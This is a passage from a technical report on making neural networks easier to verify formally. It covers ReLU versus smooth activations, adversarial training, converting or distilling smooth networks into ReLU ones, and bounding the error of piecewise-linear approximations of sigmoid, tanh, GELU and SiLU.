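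The share of negative inputs doesn't explain the accuracy gap by itself. GELU networks also drift toward negative inputs, and GPT-nano had about 89% negative inputs with either activation. When Shvetsov and colleagues controlled the share of zero outputs directly, accuracy stayed nearly flat up to about 70% and then fell sharply, while GPT-nano tolerated about 90%. Dead neurons can also be harmless. Cetin and colleagues added a penalty that encouraged zeros, which left over 30% of neurons dead, but average task accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%. Partly resetting the dead neurons' weights after every step revived almost all of them and brought the score to 46.6%. Each score comes from a single run, so these differences are too small to interpret.

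#### Normalisation and learning rate

Batch normalisation subtracts the mean from each neuron's input, which counteracts the drift. In ResNet-18, which applies it before each ReLU, only 44% of inputs were negative, and GELU led by 0.3 points. In the fully connected network, GELU led by 4.5 points without normalisation, by 3.7 with RMSNorm, which only rescales, and by 1.4 with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. But LayerNorm lowered ReLU's accuracy from 46.6% to 40.9% in this short training run, so the smaller gap was not an improvement. RMSNorm and LayerNorm also break piecewise linearity because they divide by a quantity that depends on the input, so batch normalisation is the better choice for a network meant for exact verification.

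The learning rate affects how quickly neurons become inactive. Shvetsov and colleagues found that higher rates and momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, made weights move faster in the first steps. A fair comparison would tune the rate separately for each activation, but Krause used one training recipe for every ResNet, so SiLU's poor results on the deeper networks may come from the recipe. A recipe tuned for a smooth function could disadvantage ReLU in the same way.

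#### Changing the training but keeping ReLU

Because the problem is the gradient, some methods change only the training and still deploy an ordinary ReLU network. NoisyReLU adds random noise to the output for negative inputs, but only during training. Shvetsov and colleagues found that it raised the fully connected network's accuracy from 46.6% to 49.1%, lowered MaxViT-Tiny's from 69.6% to 68.5%, and left GPT-nano almost unchanged. SUGARBSiLU computes the output with ReLU but uses a smooth function's slope for the gradient. It did worse than ReLU on all three networks, and MaxViT-Tiny's accuracy fell to 51.5%.

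Lomeli and colleagues had more success with a random mixture. For negative inputs, their network used SiLU with probability 0.3 and ReLU otherwise, then switched fully to ReLU for the last 5% of training. At the two model sizes, the resulting ReLU models had losses of 2.138 and 1.992, closing about 60% and 75% of the gaps to SiLU.

### Hard-tanh and hard-sigmoid

None of the comparisons above includes hard-tanh or hard-sigmoid, so their loss of accuracy has to be judged mainly from how they train. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) calls an activation hard-saturating if its derivative is exactly zero beyond some point on each side. Hard-tanh fits this definition, but ReLU does not, because it is flat on only one side. At an input of 2, tanh still has a slope of 0.07, so training can slowly move a saturated neuron back, while hard-tanh has a slope of zero and passes back no gradient.

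Hard-tanh preserves gradients better than tanh for inputs between −1 and 1, because its slope there is always 1, while tanh's slope is 1 only at zero and falls to 0.56 at an input of 0.8. If a gradient passes back through ten layers of tanh neurons with inputs of 0.8, the activations alone shrink it to 0.56¹⁰, or about 0.003, of its original size. Hard-tanh activations would leave it unchanged at the same inputs. Hard-tanh could therefore train faster than tanh if most inputs stay in this range and stall if many leave it, so the scale of the initial weights, normalisation and the learning rate are especially important.

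The survey *Activation Functions* (2018) cites a language-processing system whose developers reported that hard-tanh improved both speed and accuracy, but one older application is weak evidence for other networks. ReLU is the safer choice for hidden layers because it has far better evidence and needs fewer cases per neuron. Hard-tanh makes more sense on an output that must stay within limits, such as a steering command, where the gradient passes through only one saturating layer.

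Hard-sigmoid has been used in LSTMs, recurrent networks that use gates to decide how much stored information to keep. A gate produces a number between 0 and 1, usually with a sigmoid, and multiplies a stored value by it. Hard-sigmoid takes less computation than sigmoid, but because the multiplication remains, an LSTM with hard-sigmoid gates and hard-tanh elsewhere is still not piecewise linear. Switching to these activations could therefore lose accuracy without making exact verification with linear programs possible.

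### Adversarial training

Smoothness may matter more when a network trains against attacks. In adversarial training, an attack alters each training input within a permitted limit to increase the loss, and the network then learns from the altered input. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps along the loss gradient with respect to the input. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

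Adversarial training uses gradients both to construct the attack and to update the weights, and ReLU can make them less useful for both. If a neuron's input is −0.1, a slight change to the image might activate the neuron, but ReLU's slope there is zero, so the gradient through that neuron doesn't reflect this. SiLU's slope at the same point is 0.45. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) argued that better gradients produce both stronger attacks and better weight updates. In its ResNet-50 experiments, every smooth activation tested gave substantially higher robust accuracy than ReLU, and accuracy on unaltered images barely changed.

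Later studies found smaller and less consistent gains. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested the claim on CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8/255 of its range. SiLU improved on ReLU by 0.8 points, or by 1.13 with extra unlabelled training images. The other functions ranked differently with and without the extra images, and the paper described ReLU as still a good choice. It also noted that the original result came from training with weak attacks of only a few steps.

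*Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) let the network learn the shape of its activation. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the best smooth versions beat ReLU by 0.9 points without extra data and by 1.9 with it, under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that the results for smooth activations depend on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, though SiLU still beat ReLU under more advanced adversarial training. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), the smooth function CELU beat ReLU on ordinary and robust accuracy when the attack took many steps. A well-chosen smooth activation could therefore plausibly gain one or two points over ReLU, at least on CIFAR-10.

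A piecewise-linear function may capture some of this advantage. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) cites work which found that both leaky ReLU and SiLU give steadier gradients and help prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness during training. As in Lomeli's language models, ReLU's flat side may do more harm than its corner.

Verified accuracy is the percentage of test inputs for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters a correct classification. Robust accuracy is only an upper limit on verified accuracy, because an attack can miss an adversarial example. In a hypothetical case, a SiLU network resists attack on 51% of images and a ReLU network on 50%, but within its time limit a verifier proves robustness on 30% for the SiLU network and 45% for the ReLU network. The ReLU network then provides the stronger guarantee despite its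 lower robust accuracy. Most of the comparisons in this section were designed to study speed, sparsity or resistance to attack, and none reports verified accuracy or solving time.

Sparsity is a poor substitute for either, because a neuron that is inactive on almost every input may still be unstable on the region being verified and require a case split. In Cetin's ReLU model without the penalty, an average of only 911 of the 5,632 hidden neurons in each layer were active on a given token, but this average does not show how many were stable across a region.

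### Tasks that use the network's derivatives

For some tasks, the usual training method fails outright with a piecewise-linear activation. Physics-informed neural networks, for example, learn to solve a differential equation by minimising the mismatch between the equation and the network's derivatives.

A physics-informed network u can be trained to solve u″(x) = −1 on the interval from 0 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends, by penalizing (u″(x) + 1)² at sampled points and any error in the end values. The exact solution is u(x) = x(1 − x)/2. If the network is piecewise linear, its second derivative is zero everywhere except at breakpoints, where it doesn't exist. The first penalty is then 1 at practically every sampled point, whatever the weights are, so its gradient with respect to the weights is zero. Training can end at u = 0, which satisfies the end conditions but not the equation. Adding neurons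 does not help, and hard-tanh fails in the same way as ReLU.

Rewriting the problem to use only first derivatives can avoid this. The solution above also minimises the integral of u′(x)²/2 − u(x) over the interval, among functions that are zero at both ends. A piecewise-linear network has a usable first derivative on every piece, so it can approach the solution by minimising this integral. Standard finite-element methods use piecewise-linear functions in the same way.

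Piecewise-linear activations can still cause trouble when the application uses the network's first derivatives. In models of molecules, the network often predicts energy, and the force on each atom is the negative slope of that energy. A piecewise-linear energy gives a force that is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries, which can destabilise a simulation. The developer may then need to keep using the smooth network and verify a piecewise-linear approximation of it. But an approximation that matches the energy closely can still have the wrong slope, so a proof about its energy would not bound the smooth network's force.

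## Converting a trained smooth network to ReLU by fine-tuning or distillation

A developer with a trained smooth network can often get a piecewise-linear one without repeating the whole training run. ReLU conversion keeps the trained weights, replaces the activations with ReLU and continues training for a short time. Distillation trains a separate network to reproduce the original's outputs, which also lets the developer choose a smaller or simpler design. Under both methods, the new network's outputs differ somewhat from the original's.

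### ReLU conversion step by step

The method, which some papers call relufication, has four steps:

1. Measure the smooth network's accuracy on test data.
2. Replace each GELU or SiLU with ReLU and leave all the weights and biases unchanged. Accuracy usually drops at this point, because the weights suit the old activation.
3. Continue training, usually at a low learning rate, so that the updates correct the weights without erasing what the network has learned.
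4. Measure accuracy again on the same test data.

Ideally, the developer also trains a copy of the smooth network for the same extra time, since more training can change accuracy by itself.

Shvetsov and colleagues converted three GELU networks this way, training each for one extra epoch. The table shows accuracy and the share of activation inputs that were negative, both in percent.

| Network and data | Accuracy, GELU | Accuracy, converted | Negative inputs, GELU | Negative inputs, converted |
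|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | 51.49 | 51.55 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.03 | 93.05 | 58.3 | 57.7 |
| MaxViT-Tiny, ImageNet | 70.30 | 70.15 | 70.5 | 74.0 |

The ResNet lost one percentage point, and the other two networks lost almost nothing. However, the converted networks were compared with the originals, not with copies that also had an extra epoch of training. This matters most for the fully connected network, which was originally trained for only five epochs. Its gain of 0.06 points could combine a small loss from ReLU with a small gain from the longer training. Even so, it scored well above the 46.6% that the same design reached with ReLU from the start. Conversion did slightly better than training from scratch on MaxViT-Tiny and slightly worse on the ResNet.

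### Why a short training run is enough

Shvetsov and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to training, which pushes activation inputs below zero. When ReLU replaces GELU, most inputs are already negative, and GELU maps these to small values between −0.17 and 0. ReLU sets them to zero and keeps the larger positive outputs, which carry most of the signal. The share of negative inputs changes little during the extra epoch, and they conclude that conversion barely changes the weights.

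This explanation is incomplete, because the sign of an input doesn't determine how much the swap changes the neuron's output. The difference between ReLU(x) and GELU(x) is |x|·Φ(−|x|), which is the same for x and −x. It is 0.17 at both 0.75 and −0.75, but only 0.004 at both 3 and −3. The swap therefore does little damage when inputs are far from zero, and the share of negative inputs doesn't measure how many inputs are.

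The next layer's biases can also correct much of the error. ReLU's output is never below GELU's, so the swap raises every neuron's average output. If a neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution, for example, the increase has a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Let g be the vector of average increases in one layer. If the next layer has weights W and bias b, the swap adds Wg to its pre-activations on average, and changing the bias to b − Wg cancels this average shift exactly. In the example, subtracting the mean removes about 85% of the mean squared error in the neuron's output, and the weights have to correct only the remaining variation.

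Batch normalisation makes this correction automatically once training has updated its stored averages. But it also keeps inputs close to zero, where ReLU and GELU differ most, which may be why the ResNet lost more accuracy than the other two networks.

### Hardening the activation during training

Replacing a smooth activation with ReLU can significantly degrade a network's performance if no further training follows. In *λ-GELU*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) measured this degradation and tested a gradual alternative. Their activation is x·Φ(λx), where λ controls how sharply the function bends at zero. It equals GELU when λ = 1 and approaches ReLU as λ grows. Each layer learns its own λ during the first quarter of training. A fixed schedule then raises every λ linearly to about 160 while the weights continue to train. Finally, they replace the activation with ReLU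 and do no further training.

Pérez-Corral and colleagues chose λ = 160 based on the area between Φ(λx) and a unit step, which is 2/(λ√(2π)), or 0.005 at this λ. The hardened activation x·Φ(λx) equals GELU(λx)/λ. Since GELU and ReLU differ by at most 0.17, the hardened activation differs from ReLU by at most 0.17/λ. At λ = 160, swapping in ReLU changes a neuron's output by at most about 0.001.

The table gives validation accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds. Adult is a set of census records, Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and DeiT-Tiny is a small vision transformer.

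| Network and data | GELU | GELU, then swapped | Hardened | Hardened, then swapped | ReLU from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Adult | 85 | 80 | 81 | 81 | 86 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 86 | 83 | 86 | 85 | 86 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95 | 92 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74 | 67 | 74 | 72 | 73 |
| DeiT-Tiny, TinyImageNet | 71 | 68 | 71 | 72 | 71 |

The direct swap lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points, and the swap after hardening lowered it by at most 2. On Adult, however, hardening had already lowered accuracy from 85% to 81% before the swap, so the final network was only one point better than the directly swapped one. The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 is surprising if the swap changes each output by only 0.001. One possible reason is that Pérez-Corral and colleagues swapped the activation in the checkpoint with the best validation score, which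 may have been saved before λ reached 160.

Hardening does not clearly improve accuracy over using ReLU from the start. The final networks are within about a point of the ReLU ones on four of the datasets and five points behind on Adult. Hardening also takes three quarters of a full training run, so for a network that is already trained, swapping in ReLU and training briefly is likely to take less computation.

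The swap severely damaged GPT-2, a language model, with or without hardening. Pérez-Corral and colleagues suggest that language models may need training after the swap, and all successful conversions of language models have included such training.

### Converted language models

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave an early example in *MoEfication*. They wanted to save computation by running only the parts of each layer that a given input activates, which requires neurons that output exact zeros. BERT-Large used GELU, so they loaded its weights into a ReLU version and continued pretraining on Wikipedia and books. After 400 steps, the loss was close to that of the original model, whose pretraining had taken about 10,000 steps. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.1% on SST-2 (sentiment classification) and from 85.2% to 84.8% on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

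In 2023, Mirzadeh and colleagues converted two larger models by replacing GELU in Falcon 7B and SiLU in Llama 7B with ReLU, then training each model on 30 billion tokens. For Llama, this was about 3% of the original training. Average accuracy over nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2% for Falcon and from 68.4% to 67.1% for Llama. Some tasks had larger losses. For example, Falcon fell from 74.5% to 69.2% on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage.

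Some of this loss may come from the extra training and its data rather than from ReLU. To check, Mirzadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned both models with GELU and SiLU and tested all the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. All three versions of Llama scored around 35%. The three versions of Falcon scored between 26% and 28%, which is too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show much about the effect of the activation.

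In 2025, Lomeli and colleagues made the conversion part of pretraining. They trained with one activation, then switched to ReLU for the last 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps, without resetting the optimiser or warming up the learning rate again. Their schedule lowers the learning rate throughout training, to 1/29 of its peak when 10% of the steps remain and 1/60 when 5% remain. The loss jumps at the switch and then recovers quickly.

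Training with SiLU alone and then switching to ReLU did not produce a better model than training with ReLU throughout. The switch succeeded only after training with the random mixture of SiLU and ReLU described earlier, which prepares the network for both functions. The results below are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and an equal mixture.

| Training | Loss when run with ReLU |
|---|---|
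| Mixture throughout, no switch | 2.530 |
| Switch for the last 5% | 2.144 |
| Switch for the last 10% | 2.145 |
| Switch for the last 20% | 2.155 |
| ReLU throughout | 2.161 |

The same model trained and run with SiLU had a loss of 2.122. Most of the recovery therefore took at most the last 5% of training, or about 2.4 billion tokens, and a longer ReLU phase did not help. With a mixture that used SiLU 30% of the time, the converted models averaged 45.1% on twelve benchmarks at 1.5 billion parameters and 50.9% at 3 billion, which was 0.3 and 0.6 points below the SiLU models.

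These results are better than those for Falcon and Llama, but the mixture has to be in place during pretraining. Someone who starts from a finished SiLU model can't use it without a long additional training run. Converting a finished model still takes little compute compared with training a new one, and the converted Falcon and Llama models lost only one or two points.

### What conversion leaves unsolved

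Of the converted networks above, only the fully connected ones and the ResNets are piecewise linear. The others still contain softmax attention and normalisation that depends on the input.

Some also have gated layers. In the models of Lomeli and colleagues, each feedforward layer computes

y = W₂(ReLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the result is generally still quadratic. Converting Llama has the same limitation, because Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced only the SiLU inside the gate and kept the product. Deleting the gate would remove the product but also discard the matrix W₃, on which the other weights depend, so the model would probably need much more retraining.

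Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried adding ReLUs after the normalisation layers, which saved more computation and lowered average accuracy by another 0.4 points for Falcon and 0.7 for Llama. This doesn't help an exact verifier, because the normalisation layers are still there.

Even if all these operations were piecewise linear, the models would be far too large for exact verification. The 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers with 11,008 hidden neurons each, which makes about 400,000 ReLUs per token, or 400 million for a text of 1,000 tokens. Exact verifiers have handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, but only when the input region was so small that nearly all the ReLUs were stable.

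The studies of conversion don't test how hard the converted networks are to verify. Pérez-Corral and colleagues cite verification as one motive but leave the experiment to future work, and most of the other researchers wanted faster models. A developer who converts a small image classifier can expect to keep most of its accuracy, but has to run a verifier to find out whether the converted network is easier to verify than another ReLU network.

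### Distillation

In distillation, a trained network called the teacher labels inputs for a new network called the student. For a network that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, training usually minimises the average of (s(x) − t(x))² over the training inputs, where s(x) is the student's output and t(x) the teacher's. For a classifier, the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the correct class. If the teacher gives a picture of a lorry a probability of 0.80 for "lorry", 0.19 for "car" and 0.01 for "frog", the student can learn that the picture also resembles a car, which it could not learn from the label "lorry" alone.

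The student only has to match the teacher's outputs, so its internal design can be completely different. A ReLU student can copy a teacher that uses GELU, gates or attention, which makes distillation an option when swapping the activation isn't enough. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) cites earlier work with much more restricted students, including decision trees and networks with binary weights. The teacher can also label new inputs, so the developer may not need the original training data. But the student usually has to be trained from scratch, and a simpler design may be unable to reproduce everything the teacher does.

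#### R4V

Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, used distillation to bring large networks within reach of existing verifiers. Their tool, R4V, simplifies the teacher's design with three operations:

- **Drop** removes layers.
- **Scale** multiplies the size of a layer or of the input image by a chosen factor.
- **Linearize** removes the shortcut from a residual block, so that the block computes f(x) instead of x + f(x). Despite the name, f can still contain ReLUs.

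R4V then adjusts the neighbouring layers so that their sizes match and trains the new network on the teacher's outputs. It removes or shrinks layers but does not swap activations. Shriver and colleagues mention a "replace" operation only as future work. Their experiments show how much a simpler design helps a verifier, but not how well a ReLU student can copy a smooth teacher.

Shriver and colleagues tested R4V on two networks. DAVE-2 steers a car from camera images and has 82,669 neurons. DroNet steers a drone, estimates the probability of a collision, and has over 475,000 neurons. They generated 10 properties for DAVE-2 and 20 for DroNet. Each DAVE-2 property requires the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the correct angle when each pixel value in a test image can change by up to 2. Half of the DroNet properties are similar, and the other half require the collision warning to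 stay the same.

| Network and verifier | Changes to the design | Original network | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, Reluplex | All five convolutional layers removed | Not supported | 10 proved, under a minute each |
| DroNet, ERAN | First layers and two of three residual blocks removed, remaining shortcut removed | Not supported | 8 proved, 12 reported false, about 10 minutes each |
| DAVE-2, Neurify | Three convolutional and two fully connected layers removed | 10 unknown, 5.6 hours each | 10 proved, 41 minutes each |
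| DroNet, Planet | First layers and two residual blocks removed, image reduced to 10 × 10 pixels | None finished in 24 hours | 1 proved, 2 refuted, 17 unfinished |

ERAN's 12 "false" results may not be real violations, because ERAN is an incomplete verifier and Shriver and colleagues checked only its computed output bounds against the property.

Planet finished only three properties even after R4V had reduced DroNet's image from 200 × 200 pixels to 10 × 10, and refuting a property took more than 12 hours. A proof about the smaller image also covers the full-size image if each small pixel is the average of a block of original pixels, because changing every original pixel by at most 2 changes the average by at most 2. For other ways of shrinking the image, this has to be checked separately.

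#### Searching for a network that is accurate and verifiable

Removing more layers generally makes verification faster but makes the teacher harder to copy. Shriver and colleagues therefore searched for a version of DAVE-2 that had a mean squared error below 0.01 relative to the original and that let Neurify settle each of the ten properties within three hours. They began with large changes to the design and then tried smaller ones.

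| Layers removed | Neurons left | Error relative to the original | Neurify's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown, over 3 hours each |
| All but one hidden layer | 11 | 0.062 | 10 verified, in seconds |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 verified, under 3 hours each |
| Four fully connected | 81,345 | 0.008 | Could not process the network |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 verified, 3 unknown, 1 timeout |
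| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 verified, just under 3 hours each |

The last network, which had two fully connected layers removed, was the best of these. It had only 1.5% fewer neurons than the original, but Neurify could now verify all ten properties and ran 3.6 times as fast. Removing two convolutional layers eliminated almost four times as many neurons, yet Neurify left four properties undecided. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to verification time. Three of a wider set of 16 students met both conditions.

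A squared error of 0.003 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.055 from the teacher's steering angle. If the angles are in radians, this is about 3 degrees, and a squared error of 0.062 corresponds to about 14 degrees, which is a large error for a car.

Yet Reluplex proved all ten properties for the student without convolutional layers, which had exactly this error. The students with 11 and 161 neurons also had an error of 0.062. Networks of such different sizes would have the same error if they all returned nearly the same angle for every image. A network like that is easy to verify because changing the pixels hardly affects its output, and it satisfies the property whenever its nearly constant angle is within 10 degrees of the correct one. A student can therefore satisfy many properties because it has learned very little, so the number of proved properties has to be read together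 with accuracy.

Distillation took about 11 hours per student on average, although Shriver and colleagues did not try to shorten it. They expect that most candidates would need only minutes of training if the search stopped unpromising ones early.

### Training the new network to be easier to verify

R4V makes verification easier by changing the design of the network, but its distillation step trains the student only to copy the teacher. *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (Fan, Huang et al., 2019) uses distillation to lower the controller's Lipschitz constant as well as to copy the teacher. This constant is a number L such that the outputs for any two inputs x and x′ differ by at most L·‖x − x′‖. When L is small, a slight change in the controller's input changes its output only slightly, so a verifier that tracks a range of possible states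 has less uncertainty to carry from one step to the next.

The student has the same architecture and activations as the teacher, so it is no more piecewise linear. Each training step computes two gradients, one for reducing the student's error relative to the teacher and one for moving L toward a target. If the gradients roughly agree, the update follows the direction halfway between them. If they conflict, the update reduces the error but omits the component that would move L away from its target. Once the error is small enough, the method prioritizes the target for L over reducing the error.

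Fan and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to drive round an obstacle to a target area within 40 steps. Its controller had two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and a tanh output, with an estimated L of 244.3. The verifier ReachNN ran for 13 hours and returned "unknown", because its set of possible positions had grown into the forbidden area by step 15. For a student with L = 100, this happened at step 34, after 3.8 hours. For a student with L = 13.1, ReachNN verified all 40 steps in 1.3 hours, but this student turned more slowly and passed closer to the obstacle than the original controller.

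Lowering the Lipschitz constant L doesn't help every verifier. Verisig, which handles smooth networks, got further with the lower constants but still failed on all three tanh controllers. In a separate test, Sherlock, which uses mixed-integer linear programming on ReLU networks, succeeded in six seconds whether L was 8.3, 50 or 93.6. The problem was small, but the result suggests that a low L matters most for verifiers that approximate the whole network with a smooth function, and less for those that use its linear pieces.

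Fan, Huang and colleagues later added the retraining to a faster version of the verifier in *ReachNN*. On one example, the verifier returned "unknown" for the original controller after 12,718 seconds but found a proof for the student after 103 seconds. For two tanh controllers, retraining also turned "unknown" into a proof, but verification took about 70 seconds both before and after. Distillation took about four minutes on average. The tool also lets the user choose a different design for the student, so it could in principle distil a tanh controller into a ReLU one.

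For exact verifiers, a more direct aim is to reduce the number of unstable neurons, because each one can require a case split. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) describes training that encourages each neuron to stay active or inactive across all inputs near a training example. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting networks remained verifiable as the permitted input change grew, while networks from other training methods did not. In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023) instead modify a network after training. Verification tools could prove robustness for more of the modified networks than the originals, and prediction accuracy was comparable.

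These methods are easy to add to ReLU conversion because it already includes extra training. A developer could swap the activation and then train for accuracy and stable neurons at the same time. The same can be done during distillation, which can also combine several teachers. *Cocktail* (2021), for example, uses reinforcement learning to decide how much weight to give each of several expert controllers in a given situation, then distils the mixture into a single student.

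### Which network the proof covers

If the developer deploys the converted network or the student, a proof about that network applies directly. Fan and colleagues verify the system with the retrained controller, so the controller's error relative to the teacher affects how well the car drives but not whether the proof is valid. The developer still has to repeat any other tests that the original network passed, because the new one may behave differently, as in the case of the car that drove closer to the obstacle.

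If the original smooth network stays in service, low test error for the student isn't enough to transfer the proof, because test error is an average over sampled inputs and doesn't bound the difference between the two networks on other inputs. A proof about an exact copy would transfer. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts neural controllers into decision trees that give the same outputs, so a verifier can examine the tree while the network controls the system. A smooth network has no exact piecewise-linear copy, so a developer who has to keep it in service needs a surrogate with a proved error bound, which neither fine-tuning nor ordinary distillation provides.

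## Approximating a fixed smooth activation with line segments

If the smooth network must stay in use, its surrogate can keep all the trained weights and biases and replace only the activation functions, turning each curve into a chain of straight segments. A proof that uses the surrogate must account for the activation error, which is the largest gap between the chain and the curve over the inputs the neuron can receive. A short formula bounds this error for one neuron.

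### The error of one segment

Suppose a line p joins two points on a smooth function f, at x = a and x = b, and let h = b − a. For any x between a and b, there is a point ξ in the same interval such that

f(x) − p(x) = ½·f″(ξ)·(x − a)(x − b).

To prove this, fix x and define g(t) = f(t) − p(t) − c(t − a)(t − b), with c chosen to make g(x) = 0. Then g is zero at a, x and b. Between any two of these zeros the slope g′ must be zero somewhere, so g′ has at least two zeros and g″ has at least one, which we call ξ. Since g″(t) = f″(t) − 2c, c = f″(ξ)/2.

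The product (x − a)(b − x) is largest halfway along the segment, where it equals h²/4. If the second derivative never exceeds D in absolute value, then

activation error ≤ D·h²/8.

Doubling the number of equal segments halves h and so divides this bound by four. An error 100 times smaller takes only 10 times as many segments. Segments at most √(8e/D) wide are enough to reach a target error e.

The table applies this rule with e = 0.005. Beyond each interval, a straight tail stays within 0.005 of the curve. Here φ is the standard normal density.

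| Activation | Second derivative | Largest absolute value (D) | Interval | Equal segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ) | 0.096, at x ≈ ±1.32 | −5.3 to 5.3 | 17 |
| tanh | −2·tanh(x)·(1 − tanh²(x)) | 0.770, at x ≈ ±0.66 | −3 to 3 | 27 |
| GELU | (2 − x²)·φ(x) | 0.798, at x = 0 | −3 to 3 | 27 |
| SiLU | 2σ′ + x·σ″ | 0.5, at x = 0 | −7.3 to 7.3 | 52 |

### A sigmoid with an error of 0.005

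For the sigmoid, the widest permitted segment is √(8 × 0.005/0.0962) ≈ 0.645. The interval from −5.3 to 5.3 is 10.6 wide, and 10.6/0.645 ≈ 16.4, which rounds up to 17 segments. The formula slightly overestimates the error because it uses the greatest curvature everywhere. For 16 equal segments, it gives an error bound of 0.0053, but the actual error is 0.00499.

At x = −5.3 the sigmoid equals 0.00497, and it falls towards zero further left, so a flat piece at height 0.00497 stays within 0.005 of the curve for all lower inputs. A flat piece at 0.99503 does the same on the right. With these two tails, the whole approximation has 19 pieces. GELU and SiLU need a flat tail on the left and a tail of slope 1 on the right. If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron's input stays between −2 and 2, its approximation needs only 7 of the equal segments and no tails.

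Better placement reduces the number of segments considerably:

| Breakpoints | Segments from −5.3 to 5.3 |
|---|---|
| Equally spaced, on the curve | 17 |
| Equally spaced, shifted off the curve | 12 |
| Unevenly spaced, on the curve | 11 |
| Unevenly spaced, shifted off the curve | 7 |

Shifting the breakpoints works because a segment joining two points on the curve stays on one side of it wherever the curve bends only one way. For positive x, the sigmoid bends downwards, so every segment lies below it. Raising the breakpoints by half the largest gap makes the chain too high at the breakpoints and too low between them by equal amounts, which halves the error to D·h²/16. For negative x, the breakpoints move down by the same rule, and the breakpoint at x = 0 stays on the curve. Segments can then be about 0.91 wide, so 12 are enough.

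Uneven spacing puts short segments where the curve bends sharply and long ones where it is nearly straight. The sigmoid's second derivative has magnitude 0.017 at x = 4 and 0.096 at x = 1.32, so a segment near 4 can be more than twice as wide as one near 1.32 for the same error. One segment can also span x = 0, where the curvature changes sign.

### Two ways to choose the breakpoints

The first method, dynamic programming, finds the best unevenly spaced breakpoints for a given number of segments. Bellman and Kotkin (1962) applied it to continuous functions in *On the Approximation of Curves by Line Segments Using Dynamic Programming — II*. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues adapted it to network verification in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*.

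Their version places grid points 0, 1, …, J across the input range and allows breakpoints only at these points, on the curve. Let E(i, j) be the largest error, measured at the grid points, of the segment from point i to point j. Let V(i, q) be the smallest worst-case error that q segments can achieve from point i to the right-hand end. With one segment left there is no choice, so V(i, 1) = E(i, J). Otherwise,

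V(i, q) = min over j of max( E(i, j), V(j, q − 1) ),

where j runs over the grid points to the right of i, and V(J, q) = 0. The program tries every possible end for the next segment, looks up the best way to cover the rest, and keeps the choice whose worst error is smallest. V(0, k) is the best error for k segments. The same run also gives the best error for every smaller number of segments, which is useful for deciding how many segments each neuron should have.

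Schwartz and colleagues give a running time proportional to J³k, or about 16 billion steps for 1,000 grid points and 16 segments. Computing each E(i, j) once and storing it reduces this to about J³ + J²k. On their smallest benchmarks, choosing the breakpoints took longer than the verification, but on the three largest it took a negligible share of the time.

The error could be larger between grid points than at them, so checking only the grid points does not guarantee the error bound. Schwartz and colleagues prove that the excess is at most the grid spacing times the sum of the curve's steepest slope and the segments' steepest slope. For a sigmoid with 1,000 grid steps from −5.3 to 5.3, this correction is about 0.0053, as large as the error allowed in the example above. They left the correction out of their experiments because it was negligible in the cases they checked by hand. Using the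 second derivative gives a far smaller correction. No breakpoint falls inside a grid step, so the bound D·h²/8 applies to the difference between the curve and the chain, where h is the grid spacing. This limits the excess to about 0.000001.

The second method, minimax fitting, looks for the line with the smallest possible maximum error and does not require the line to touch the curve at its ends. On any interval, the best line has errors of equal size and alternating sign at three points. The Remez algorithm finds it as follows:

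1. Pick the two ends of the interval and a point between them.
2. Compute the line whose errors at these points are e, −e and e.
3. Find where the error is actually largest, and move one of the points there.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the points stop moving.

Where the curve bends only one way, the line from step 2 starts out parallel to the chord, and moving the middle point once is enough. For a sigmoid, step 3 is exact because the error is largest where the curve's slope equals the line's slope m, and σ(1 − σ) = m is a quadratic in σ.

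A program can lengthen a segment until e reaches the target, then start the next one. The segments join automatically wherever the curve keeps bending in the same direction, because each ends at the same distance e from the curve, on the same side. This produces the seven-segment approximation of the sigmoid in the table, with small adjustments at x = 0 and at the tails. The dynamic programme above would need 11 segments because it keeps its breakpoints on the curve.

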